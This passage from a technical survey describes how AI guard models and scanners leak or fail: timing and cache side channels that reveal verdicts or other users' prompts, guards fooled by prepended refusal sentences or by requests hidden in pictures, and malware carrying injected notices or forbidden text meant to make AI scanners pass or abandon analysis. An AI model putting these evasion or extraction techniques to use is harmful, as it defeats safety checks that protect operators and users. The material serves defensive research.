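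*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) offers a compromise in which the user chooses a release time from a public grid before the computation starts. The server holds the result until then, so someone watching the network learns only which time the user chose. This works if the user can predict how long the request will take. If the server instead chose the release time after finishing, that choice would leak some information, though less than the exact finishing time would.

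### Caching rejections

Averaging only works if the observer can repeat a measurement. Villa and colleagues therefore suggest keeping each rejected input in a cache for a limited time and checking the cache before any other filter. The first request still reveals how long the original filter took, but repeats all get the same quick rejection. The cache adds little overhead and avoids rechecking repeated inputs. Entries expire, so a false positive or outdated decision doesn't last forever.

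The cache would have disrupted the DALL·E 2 experiment, which relied on repeated requests to reduce noise. It is less effective against an observer who averages over many different inputs of the same kind, because each of them is new to the cache. It can also disadvantage honest users. DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt that it had rejected earlier, but a cache would repeat the rejection until the entry expired.

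A cache shared by all users can create its own timing leak, because an unusually quick rejection may show that somebody else recently sent the same text. Debenedetti and colleagues found this kind of dependency between users in filters that remember earlier requests. A separate cache for each account avoids the leak, but an observer with several accounts can then measure the same input several times. Cached rejections also need the same artificial delay as other rejections, or their speed will reveal that they were cached.

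### When a guard writes before it decides

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. If answers of one class tend to be longer than those of another, the response time reveals something about the class. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured this leak in models that sort a text into one of two classes and then explain the choice. They assume an observer who watches an encrypted connection, knows the task, and can use the same service to learn how long each kind of answer usually is.

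The researchers tested 12 classification tasks, using 200 inputs per task to set a length threshold and another 200 to test it. The threshold was a linear function of input length, because longer inputs tend to produce longer explanations. They scored the observer by the precision of its guesses, averaged over the two classes, where 50% is chance.

With Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, the token count alone gave an average score of 63.1% when the examples in the prompt all had short explanations and 66.7% when they all had long ones. The leak grew when the examples had longer explanations for the class that the model already tended to explain at length. With such examples, the score on five of the tasks was 86.9% for GPT-4o and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini. The effect varied by task, and on one of the 12 the score stayed close to chance.

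An observer who can't count tokens can estimate their number from the response time. On a local machine, time and token count had a correlation of at least 0.987. For GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, the correlation was only 0.370, partly because other customers' requests changed the speed. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by sending requests to measure the current speed, and still reached 74.7%. The noise of a busy service therefore provides limited protection.

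In these experiments, the user sees the classifier's explanation. An isolated guard may keep its explanation private, but if it writes the explanation before giving a verdict, the user has to wait while it writes. The length of the delay could then reveal the verdict, or how difficult the case was for the guard to classify. It could also show which allowed messages were nearly blocked, which the user can't tell from the verdict alone.

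Later measurements on general models make this plausible. *LSPO* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, treats response length as a sign of how difficult a problem is for a model, and cites work showing that incorrect answers tend to be longer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o used an average of 141 tokens on logic problems with familiar operators and 343 on problems with unfamiliar ones, although its accuracy was 99.5% on both. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the difference would be about four seconds, which is easily long enough to notice. None of these models was acting as a guard, so the size of the leak from a guard that reasons has yet to be measured.

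Zhang and colleagues raise a related possibility for systems that check text against a list of rules. If the model explains each violation, a longer response may reveal how many rules the text broke, and therefore something about the hidden rules.

Telling a model to write explanations of a fixed length adds little overhead but is unreliable. Asking for 60 words reduced the observer's score on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% in three highly vulnerable tasks, but the score for Gemma2-9B rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. Padding every response to the longest expected length is more reliable, but the overhead depends on how much the lengths vary. In the researchers' translation experiments, where length leaked the target language, padding the token count increased response time by an average of 93% for one model and about 13% for two others.

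Because users don't see a guard's explanation, the guard can give its verdict first and the system can act on it while the guard writes the explanation for the logs. The length of the explanation then doesn't affect the user's wait, but the guard can't use the written reasoning to reach a better verdict. If the guard needs to reason first, the operator can give every message the same time budget and hold early verdicts until it runs out, which makes easy messages as slow as hard ones.

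## Leaks through shared caches, processors and networks

The delays described so far come from the guard's work on the observer's own message. But a guard usually runs on shared machinery. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists guardrails, schedulers and cache memory among the resources that all requests to a service share. One person's message can therefore affect another person's response times, even if neither can call the guard directly.

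Researchers have measured such effects on main models and on the prompts people send them, but not on guards. Any conclusion about guards is therefore an inference, and it is weakest where a guard differs most from a chatbot.

### How prefix caches leak

A language model computes numbers called keys and values for each token in a prompt and uses them when it processes later tokens. In a model that processes text from left to right, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore have the same keys and values until they diverge, so a server can store these numbers in a prefix cache and reuse them. If a new prompt starts with the same tokens as a stored one, the server has a cache hit and computes only the rest. On a miss, it computes everything, and the first token of the reply arrives later.

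When users share a prompt cache, a fast reply is evidence that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Anyone with an ordinary account can look for this. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested commercial services for the leak and found caches shared between users at 7 of 17 providers. Timing that reveals a cache is also a clue to the model's architecture, because only a left-to-right model can reuse a prefix in this way.

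The same reasoning applies to a guard that is a language model. Such a guard usually reads the operator's instructions first, then the user's message. Every check gets a cache hit on the instructions, so that hit reveals nothing. A longer hit means someone else's message began the same way, and the guard may then reach its verdict sooner. The leak would mostly expose other users' messages. The policy would be harder to extract because an outsider can't change what comes before the message. Many small text classifiers read a message in both directions at once, so they have no prefix to reuse.

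### What has changed since the audit

Providers responded to the audit by restricting cache sharing to requests from the same account, according to *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). Fahey (2026, *CacheProbe*) tested this separation at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. But sharing returned when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many providers under its own credentials. The provider therefore sees one customer and lets all the gateway's traffic use one cache.

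Groq's replies include a count of cached tokens, which showed a hit in every test between two OpenRouter accounts. Response times alone would not have revealed the sharing, because they didn't reach Fahey's strict threshold for significance. For Fireworks, the evidence came from response times. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests reported a hit, far below the 50% that Fahey required for a positive result from the token counts. Those hits are still evidence of sharing, because the prompts were random strings with 3,891 tokens in common, a match that two strangers would not produce by accident. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter.

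Fahey suggests that gateways pass on an identifier for each user and that providers divide the cache by that identifier. This may not be enough if a request passes through several resellers. In a study of five gateways, *KeyPooling* (2026) found that a later reseller can overwrite the label an earlier one used to keep its customers apart. It also found that requests crossed between customers only when they landed in the same part of the pool, so using a gateway does not by itself prove a leak.

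An operator who calls a guard model through a pooled gateway puts the guard's instructions in a cache that strangers may be able to test. An outsider who guessed the opening of those instructions could then confirm the guess. Fahey names recovering an application's instructions as a possible consequence, but used random text and recovered no instructions. Even without a gateway, a company that checks all its customers' messages under one account puts them in one cache, and the provider's separation of accounts doesn't separate those customers from each other.

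Sun and Xiao measured this weakness on a test service that ran a real model on two servers. The service kept accounts apart, but an observer inside the victim's account still picked the right prompt from eight candidates in 27.7% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. They are mainly concerned about AI agents that use their owner's key and may follow instructions hidden in a web page.

### How clearly a hit shows

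*Mirage* describes a cache defence that delays fast replies so that they look slow, and measures the leak this defence is meant to close. The test sent the same prompt each time and varied only the contents of the cache, so differences in the generated text couldn't influence the result. It then used classifiers to try to tell cache hits from misses, with the following AUCs.

| Timing the observer used | Llama-3-8B, undefended | Llama-3-8B, defended | DeepSeek-14B, undefended | DeepSeek-14B, defended |
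|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Gaps between later tokens | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The second row shows why delaying only the first token would fail. Mirage instead delays every token in the reply by the same amount. It counts how many different continuations an account tries after a sensitive opening and lets the first one through at normal speed. After that, it delays each reply so that its latency is at least about the 97th percentile of recent cache misses. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary visitor waited 150 ms for the first token, while an account that had triggered the defence waited 418 ms.

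The defended values slightly overstate the leak, because the test reports the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which cannot fall below 0.5. A small real leak probably remains. Each account gets one reply at full speed per sensitive opening, so the scheme relies on the operator to limit how many accounts one person can open, and it pools anonymous traffic for the same reason.

In a side experiment, Mirage drew each hit's release time at random from the distribution of recent misses instead of holding hits to the slow end. The average added delay fell from 35 to 10 ms, but the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The misses in the attack required a full computation from scratch and were slower than typical recent misses, so the delayed hits still returned too early to match them. A provider that adds the rejection delays proposed by Villa and colleagues could make the same mistake if it draws them from past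 successes and the observer's requests are unusual.

Larger models leak more, because a cache hit saves them more computing time. In one attack that Mirage reproduced, the observer had to pick the next token of another user's prompt from 467 candidates. The success rate was 92.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2% for a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Many guards are small models, so they would probably leak much less than the chatbots they protect.

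A semantic cache leaks more than a prefix cache. It stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning, so a hit skips the main model. In Mirage's tests, hits saved about 70 to 450 ms and were almost perfectly recognisable, with AUCs of at least 0.99. A guard that reused its verdicts for similar messages could leak in the same way, though each hit would save less time because a guard does less work than a chatbot.

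### The most that one measurement can reveal

An AUC describes the classifiers that somebody happened to try. Sun and Xiao wanted a limit that holds for every possible observer, and used the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The maximum runs over all sets of outcomes A, and the sum over all single outcomes x. TV is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. It is the largest advantage an observer can gain from one measurement. If hits and misses are equally likely, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

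Suppose the observer can only tell whether a reply was fast or slow.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 80% | 20% |
| Miss | 30% | 70% |

The distance is ½(|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5. The best rule is to guess "hit" after a fast reply and "miss" after a slow one. This rule is right for 80% of hits and 70% of misses, or 75% overall, which equals (1 + 0.5)/2.

A server can delay replies but not speed them up. If it delays five of every eight fast hits at random, the share of hits that are fast falls to 30%, the same as for misses. The distance drops to 0, so the observer can only guess. This delays half of all hits and no misses.

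Sun and Xiao prove the general version of this rule. A release schedule can completely hide the difference between hits and misses only if it is at least as slow as both original distributions at every quantile. For example, the median release can't be earlier than the median hit or the median miss. When misses are slower at every quantile, releasing hits on the misses' schedule hides the difference with the least added delay.

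Their system, Isonomy, applies this to each request separately. It compares a request that benefits from a stranger's cached text with its "miss twin", the same request under the same load but without that benefit. A release time is secure to within ε if the total variation distance between its distributions in the two cases is at most ε. One version predicts when the twin's first token would have been ready and holds the real one until a slightly randomised time based on that prediction. The other reserves the computing steps that the twin would have needed and fills them with other customers' work where it can.

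The guarantee covers one measurement per opening, because the observer's own request puts the text in the cache and spoils the next measurement. If the entry leaves the cache before the next request, the observer can measure again. Mirage's analysis bounds the advantage after R independent measurements by 1 − (1 − ε)^R, so with an ε of 0.01, the advantage is at most 0.18 after 20 measurements. The sample-size calculation for response times describes the same gain from repetition.

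Without protection, an observer of Sun and Xiao's test service gained an advantage of at most 0.249 (about 62% accuracy) when 7,168 tokens matched. When 2,048 tokens matched, the advantage was at most 0.093 and hard to distinguish from noise. With Isonomy, all results were within noise. A better classifier than the one they tested might gain a larger advantage. The measured advantages were much lower than Mirage's AUCs would suggest, perhaps because Sun and Xiao's servers were busier. Most chat messages are far shorter than 2,048 tokens, so a guard that checks them one at a time would leak little this way, but one that reads long documents could leak more.

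Using several servers or a mixture-of-experts model complicates the defence. Many services send a request to the server that already holds its prefix, so a hit may join a different queue from a miss. When a second server came back into use, an observer could detect hits with an advantage of up to 0.433, even though each server hid its own hits. Isonomy avoids this by choosing the twin's server without using strangers' text. Mixture-of-experts models activate different parts for different text. On one of them, the version of Isonomy that reserves computing steps initially left an observer with an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80, so Sun and Xiao had to add corrections for the content.

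They also looked for a more general leak, in which one customer's work slows another's. They sent prompts of about 100,000 tokens to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services and timed short requests sent around the same time. The long prompts had no detectable effect on the timing of the short requests. If this holds for guards on the same services, an outsider can't learn that a guard is busy with someone else's message by timing unrelated requests.

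### What separation costs

Sun and Xiao compared several defences on two servers under full load. Throughput is relative to unprotected sharing, and the last column gives the range of changes in the 90th-percentile time to first token for the first workload. The figures for no reuse are calculated from the other results.

| Defence | Throughput, mostly reuse within accounts | Throughput, more reuse between accounts | Change in waiting time |
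|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each account | 0.945 | 0.802 | 0.01 to 0.15 s |
| No reuse between requests | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.2 to 3.8 s |
| Isonomy with predicted release | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.04 to 0.25 s |
| Isonomy with reserved computing steps | 0.477 | 0.512 | 1.2 to 2.8 s |

Simple padding doesn't reduce throughput, but it had to add between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request to bring every advantage down to 0.10 or less. Predicted release is better because each request waits only as long as its own twin would have. At quiet times, when replies are otherwise quick, it still raised the 90th-percentile wait by between 0.22 and 0.46 seconds, and the system couldn't meet a target of half a second. An input filter that has to finish before the main model starts would add that delay to the user's wait.

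Giving customers separate caches lowers throughput by an amount that depends almost entirely on how much text they have in common. The drop was 5% in one of these workloads and 20% in the other. In Mirage's test with Llama-3-8B, the service handled about 1.6 times as many requests at high load with a shared cache as with separate ones.

Keeping accounts' caches separate should require little extra computation for a guard. The text its requests share is mostly the operator's instructions, which are the same for everyone and reveal nothing about any user. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and a message 200, sharing only the instructions still avoids reprocessing 91% of the tokens. CacheSolidarity, an earlier design that Sun and Xiao rebuilt for comparison, takes roughly this approach, letting accounts share cached text only up to the point where it was first reused between them. Observers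 identified the right prompt among eight in 12.8% and 12.1% of trials, close to the 12.5% expected by chance, though Sun and Xiao caution that this shows only that their own probes found nothing.

### Processors and their power states

Older attacks that measured power use, emissions or memory access targeted a model's weights or architecture. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) instead inferred a model's decision about an input.

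One attack targeted the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors, which speeds up the multiplications that neural networks need. To save power, the processor switches off parts of this unit when it is idle, and turning them back on takes time. After a long pause, a single multiplication took up to 20,000 clock cycles longer, or about 7 microseconds at an assumed 3 GHz. A program on the same processor core can time its own multiplication to work out how recently another program used the unit. The attacker must be able to run code on that core, but doesn't need the model's output or confidence scores.

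The leak is largest for models whose computation depends on the input. An early-exit model stops once its confidence is high enough, so the matrix unit falls idle sooner. Kalyanapu and colleagues used this to infer whether an input had been in the training data, since models tend to have higher confidence on their training examples. They were right in 99.72% of cases for an early-exit image classifier and 81% for a transformer. For the transformer, they correctly classified 78% of the training examples and 84% of the others, so by the definition above the total variation distance was at least 0.78 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.62. They also identified which expert a mixture-of-experts model had used, with no errors.

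None of these models was a guard, but an early-exit guard would stop quickly on messages that are clearly harmless or clearly forbidden and continue on doubtful ones. Another program on the same core could then learn how close a message was to the borderline. The same would apply to a guard that passes only doubtful messages to a larger classifier. The risk is greatest for operators who run small guards on rented processors. This method does not work against a guard that runs on a separate machine.

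Confidential computing doesn't necessarily prevent these leaks. It runs a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read. But an enclave doesn't hide how long the shared hardware takes, and Kalyanapu and colleagues could still see the delays when the matrix unit was working inside one of Intel's SGX enclaves.

There is less evidence about graphics processors, where most large models run. Kalyanapu and colleagues expect the matrix units in these chips to leak in a similar way, but their measurements are from Intel's processors. They cite earlier work that exploited changes in clock speed on integrated graphics chips. Sun and Xiao mention a different leak, which arises when servers process several customers' requests together. Researchers have found traces of one request in the numerical output of another. Isonomy doesn't address this leak,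 because delaying a reply doesn't change the numbers in it.

Keeping the matrix unit in a constant power state removes the timing differences but uses up to 12% more power. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider it most practical to switch the unit off whenever the processor changes programs, which adds an overhead of 2% to 12%, depending on how often the programs change. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that addresses the most serious variants. An operator can also reserve whole cores or machines for the guard, which keeps other programs off that hardware but leaves capacity idle when few messages arrive. The prefix cache still needs to be divided, because the product's own users share the reserved machine.

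### Encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same public Wi-Fi, shares only the connection with the user. Chatbots usually stream their answers in small pieces. Encryption adds only a constant amount to the length of each piece, so the eavesdropper gets a detailed record of the pieces' sizes as well as their timing.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used such records to infer what a conversation was about. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted packets. They tested the classifiers on phrasings not used in training and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models,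 and between 71% and 94% for the rest.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because a few false alarms would change it greatly. When the eavesdropper finds half of the conversations (50% recall), the projected precision for several models drops from 100% to 10.5%, which is what one false alarm in about 2,350 unrelated conversations would produce. A test of that size could also produce no false alarms even if the true rate were 1 in 780, in which case precision at 20% recall would be about 1.5%. The topic leak is well established, but the evidence that it could be used for mass surveillance is extrapolated, as McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge.

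They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. Sending tokens in groups makes the text appear less smoothly, while adding fake packets preserves the speed but doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the two researchers reported the problem.

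The study didn't test whether an eavesdropper can detect that a filter has blocked a request. Some providers' content filters stopped a few of the unrelated questions, and the data exclude those conversations. Detecting a block is probably easier than detecting a topic, because a stock refusal has the same length every time and is usually much shorter than an answer. Randomly padding each piece of a reply would hide little if the whole reply is one short piece, so the provider would have to pad the complete reply and delay it as well. An output filter that checks several tokens before releasing them may also make eavesdropping harder, because it sends the tokens in groups.

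Speculative decoding creates a related leak. A small model drafts several tokens, the main model checks them together, and the server keeps the ones that match what the main model would have written. Predictable passages therefore arrive faster than surprising ones. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these timing differences to distinguish between prompts and, in some active attacks, to recover sensitive information. A main model's standard refusal is very predictable, so it might arrive noticeably fast. A stored block message needs no decoding, so timing could help an eavesdropper tell a block from a refusal even if the wording is identical. Sending tokens at a constant rate would hide the timing differences but slow down predictable passages.

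If the guard runs as an external service, anyone who can watch its link to the main system can observe the traffic between them. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not its length, so a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" reveals its verdict through the two-character difference. Adding the name of a policy category would reveal more. Few outsiders can observe a link between data centres, and the guard can prevent the leak by padding every reply to the same length. This takes only a few extra bytes, much less overhead than for a chatbot, because a verdict is short and nobody needs to see it appear word by word.

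## Material that outsiders write and the guard must read

An outsider who can't observe the guard's hardware or network traffic can still give it things to read. This shared input includes mail, files and the main model's answers, which depend partly on user messages and web pages. Outsiders can use it to influence the guard's current decision, and also its later decisions if the operator retrains the guard on the same material. If the operator pools everyone's material, the guard's decision about one person's message can depend on what somebody else sent.

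### When the guard and the main model read different versions

The guard often checks a different version of a request than the main model answers. A text classifier may receive only the words of a message that also contains a picture, or a scanner may read only the start of a long file. For a request x, let a(x) be the version the input filter reads and b(x) the version the main model f reads. The user sees f(b(x)) if the filter passes a(x), and a stock message otherwise.

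If a harmful request and a harmless one have the same a(x), the filter has to treat them the same way, however accurate it is. On a set of such requests, its recall equals its false positive rate, so it can't separate the two classes.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* measured an extreme case. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests as text, then sent pictures of the same words with a fixed sentence in the text field.

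| Guard | What it reads | Blocked as text | Blocked as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The two text guards also passed all 200 harmless requests that the researchers sent as pictures. Their decision never changed because no part of the pictures reached them. An outsider who notices this learns which kinds of content the guard reads.

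A count of refusals can hide this gap. With InternVL3-8B as the main model and the requests in pictures, the system declined 100 of 100 requests with the image-reading guard and 91 of 100 with a text guard. The image-reading guard produced 99 of those 100 refusals, but the main model produced all 91 of the refusals in the text-guard test. Without a guard, Pixtral-12B was less safe and gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests. With the two text guards, that rate was 59% and 61%, and the image-reading guard cut it to 2%.

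The researchers turned this into a general measure, the guard's share of the refusals credited to it:

share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + main model refusals)

No request counts twice, because the main model never sees a request that the guard blocks. An outsider needs a statistical method like Hackett and Garraghan's to tell the guard's blocks from the main model's refusals, but an operator knows the guard's stock message and can count it in stored replies. The next table shows WildGuard's results per 100 requests for two main models and two ways of disguising a request.

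| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Main model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in a picture | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the sender wrote it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a live system, where the guard receives only the disguised request. It can occur in a test, because benchmark files store the plain request next to the disguised one and a testing program may pass the wrong one to the guard. This makes the guard look far more useful than it is. WildGuard reduced successful attacks by 38 to 59 percentage points when it was given the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when it was given the disguised one. The researchers found other testing software that makes this mistake easy, but they found no published results inflated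 by it.

The share shows whether the guard or the main model declined requests, not how much harm the guard prevented. A guard with a share of 99% may have blocked only requests that the main model would have refused anyway. The shares above come from one guard and two fairly small main models. The researchers chose the measure after collecting their first data, then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations.

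A guard that reads everything the main model reads closes the gap, but it then makes its usual mistakes on more kinds of content. The text results imply that WildGuard wrongly blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests written to look dangerous. It had no false positives on pictures, but only because it never blocked anything. An operator without a suitable guard can refuse to accept pictures, but honest users then lose a useful feature.

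### Guards that treat a refusal as a sign of safety

An output filter can receive the complete answer and still misjudge it because of a pattern in its training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two public datasets for training guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on this data can learn that refusal wording makes a response safe, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

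To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a short refusal to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three refusals changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals. The table shows the results when the added sentence came at the start of the response.

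| Guard | Training data | Changed by a refusal | Changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of only refusing. This variety may be why the last two guards relied so little on refusal wording, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data, also had the weakness. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was more vulnerable by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points.

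Isolation offers little protection here, because anyone can look for such patterns in a public dataset without access to the guards that companies trained on it.

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards without retraining them. In each guard, they searched for a small set of components (attention heads and neurons) that produced the mistaken verdicts. They aimed to divide the guard into one part that reproduced its correct verdicts and another that reproduced its mistakes. They then permanently switched off the second part, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. The search needed one graphics processor.

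| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed to harmless, WildGuardTest (seven guards) | 16.39% | 3.44% |
| Verdicts changed to harmless, Aegis2 test set (seven guards) | 20.35% | 4.14% |
| "Refusal" labels wrongly triggered (five guards) | 25.27% | 7.66% |
| F1 for harmfulness, unmodified WildGuardTest responses | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| F1 for recognising refusals, unmodified responses | 87.1% | 86.6% |

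The third row covers a separate output, found in five of the guards, that classifies whether a response is a refusal. The search used only refusals at the start of a response, but the repair also worked on most guards when the refusal came in the middle or at the end. GuardReasoner 1B improved least, and the refusals still changed 11.7% of its verdicts on WildGuardTest after the repair.

Although F1 stayed nearly constant, average recall on unmodified responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen. The published recall and F1 values imply that the average false positive rate on WildGuardTest rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, it roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from guards flagging more responses of every kind. That can't explain all of it, because the larger Qwen3Guard's rate of changed verdicts fell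 from 6.0% to zero while its false positive rate rose only from about 4.9% to 5.1%.

### Text addressed to AI scanners

Malware authors have started to put text in their files that is meant for language models. This text doesn't affect how the program runs. It matters only if a scanner gives the file to a language model that doesn't reliably separate the material it should judge from the instructions it should follow.

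In the simplest version, an attacker embeds instructions in a file to persuade the model that the file is harmless. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an apparently unfinished program with such instructions that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in June 2025. The researchers gave its code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model followed the instructions.

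A larger test produced mixed results. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its network with thousands of lines of repeated notices telling AI auditors that the code was safe. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers added similar notices to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. One low-cost model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. But large numbers of notices often made models more likely to flag a script, and detection reached 99% when notices made up a large part of a file.

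Cloudflare also found that detection was lowest when notices made up only a tiny part of a file, but file size may explain much of this effect. A few notices are a tiny part of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most malicious code in the largest files with or without notices. The published detection rates also leave out replies that didn't follow the required format, which some of the stronger models produced when there were many notices. A scanner has to handle those replies somehow, so the rates don't fully describe how the system would perform.

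Other malware authors try to make the model stop analyzing the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that begins with text about nuclear and biological weapons. If a scanner sends the start of the file to a language model, the model may refuse, or a guard may block the request, before the scanner reaches the malicious code. The attacker can thus disable a malware scanner by deliberately triggering a guard designed to keep the underlying chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

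Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* estimates that the Hades campaign involved 37 Python and 106 JavaScript packages. It also mentions one user who gave the file to Claude Fable 5 and received a notice that the chat had paused. The text can therefore interrupt a general chatbot, but a single informal test is weak evidence about dedicated scanners. Conventional methods, such as matching known patterns and watching what a program does, still work on these files.

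A third approach is to imitate a technical fault. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac data-stealing malware that the company links to North Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as memory errors and expired credentials, meant to make an AI tool abort or refuse the analysis. The messages show the author's intent but aren't evidence that the technique works.

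Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, putting working code ahead of standard library code, replacing reassuring variable names with neutral ones, and asking the model about specific kinds of abuse. Removing comments takes almost no effort, but it discards evidence, since a comment addressed to an AI auditor is itself suspicious. A scanner can keep this evidence by checking the comments separately.

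A scanner should also treat a refusal, a block or a garbled reply as a missing verdict, never as a clean one. It can then hold the file or send it for conventional analysis, but outsiders can create extra work for the operator by sending many files that models refuse to read. TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* relays advice to isolate AI analysis systems, which limits the damage if a model follows instructions in a file.

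### Training data collected from outsiders

Spam and malware change, so operators have to retrain their guards on recent samples. Many of these samples come from customers' machines or from public services where anyone can upload a file. Outsiders can therefore poison the training data by supplying samples that teach the guard a mistake. They usually don't control the labels, but a correctly labeled sample can still teach the guard to associate an irrelevant feature with safety. The refusal shortcut shows that guards can learn such associations even when nobody plants them.

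One defence is to inspect the trained guard with a second classifier, trained on many clean and poisoned models to recognise traces of poisoning. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that this defence detected one earlier form of poisoning in malware classifiers with an AUC of 0.919, but missed a more selective form. Even if a detector scores well against known methods, passing its inspection is therefore weak evidence that a guard is clean.

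Another defence looks for suspicious groups of similar samples, since an attacker often has to contribute many of them. This can create a new leak, because whether the filter removes one person's samples then depends on what other people contributed. Debenedetti and colleagues measured the effect in federated learning, in which many devices help to train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other. An observer who took part in the training could guess whether a particular participant was present by checking how well the model learned from the observer's own data. The guess was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong method that didn't use the leak. The test had only a few participants and ten repetitions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

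They also tested a defence called activation clustering, which groups training examples by the internal activity they cause in a model and removes unusually small groups. An attacker can add copies to bring a group just below the minimum size the defence keeps, so that one more record determines whether the group is removed. In a test on 50 image classifiers, removal of the group proved that the record was absent. When the group was kept, the record was present only 70% of the time, because unrelated images also fell into some groups.

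### How removing duplicates links people's data

Developers remove duplicates from training data partly to protect privacy, since models tend to memorise repeated text and images. But duplicate removal makes whether one person's record is kept depend on other people's data. Suppose a filter deletes every copy of any record that appears more than once. If an outsider has contributed a copy of someone else's record, the filter keeps the copy only if the original is absent. The outsider can therefore find out whether the original was in the data by testing whether the model has learned the copy.

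Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a training set. It matters when membership is sensitive, for example in a set of patients' records. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it with 250 target images on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures. The table shows what share of the images in the training set they identified at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

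| Duplicate removal | Best earlier method | Using the leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | Not applicable |
| Delete all copies | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| Keep one of several exact copies | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| Keep one of several near copies | 2.9% | 90.4% |

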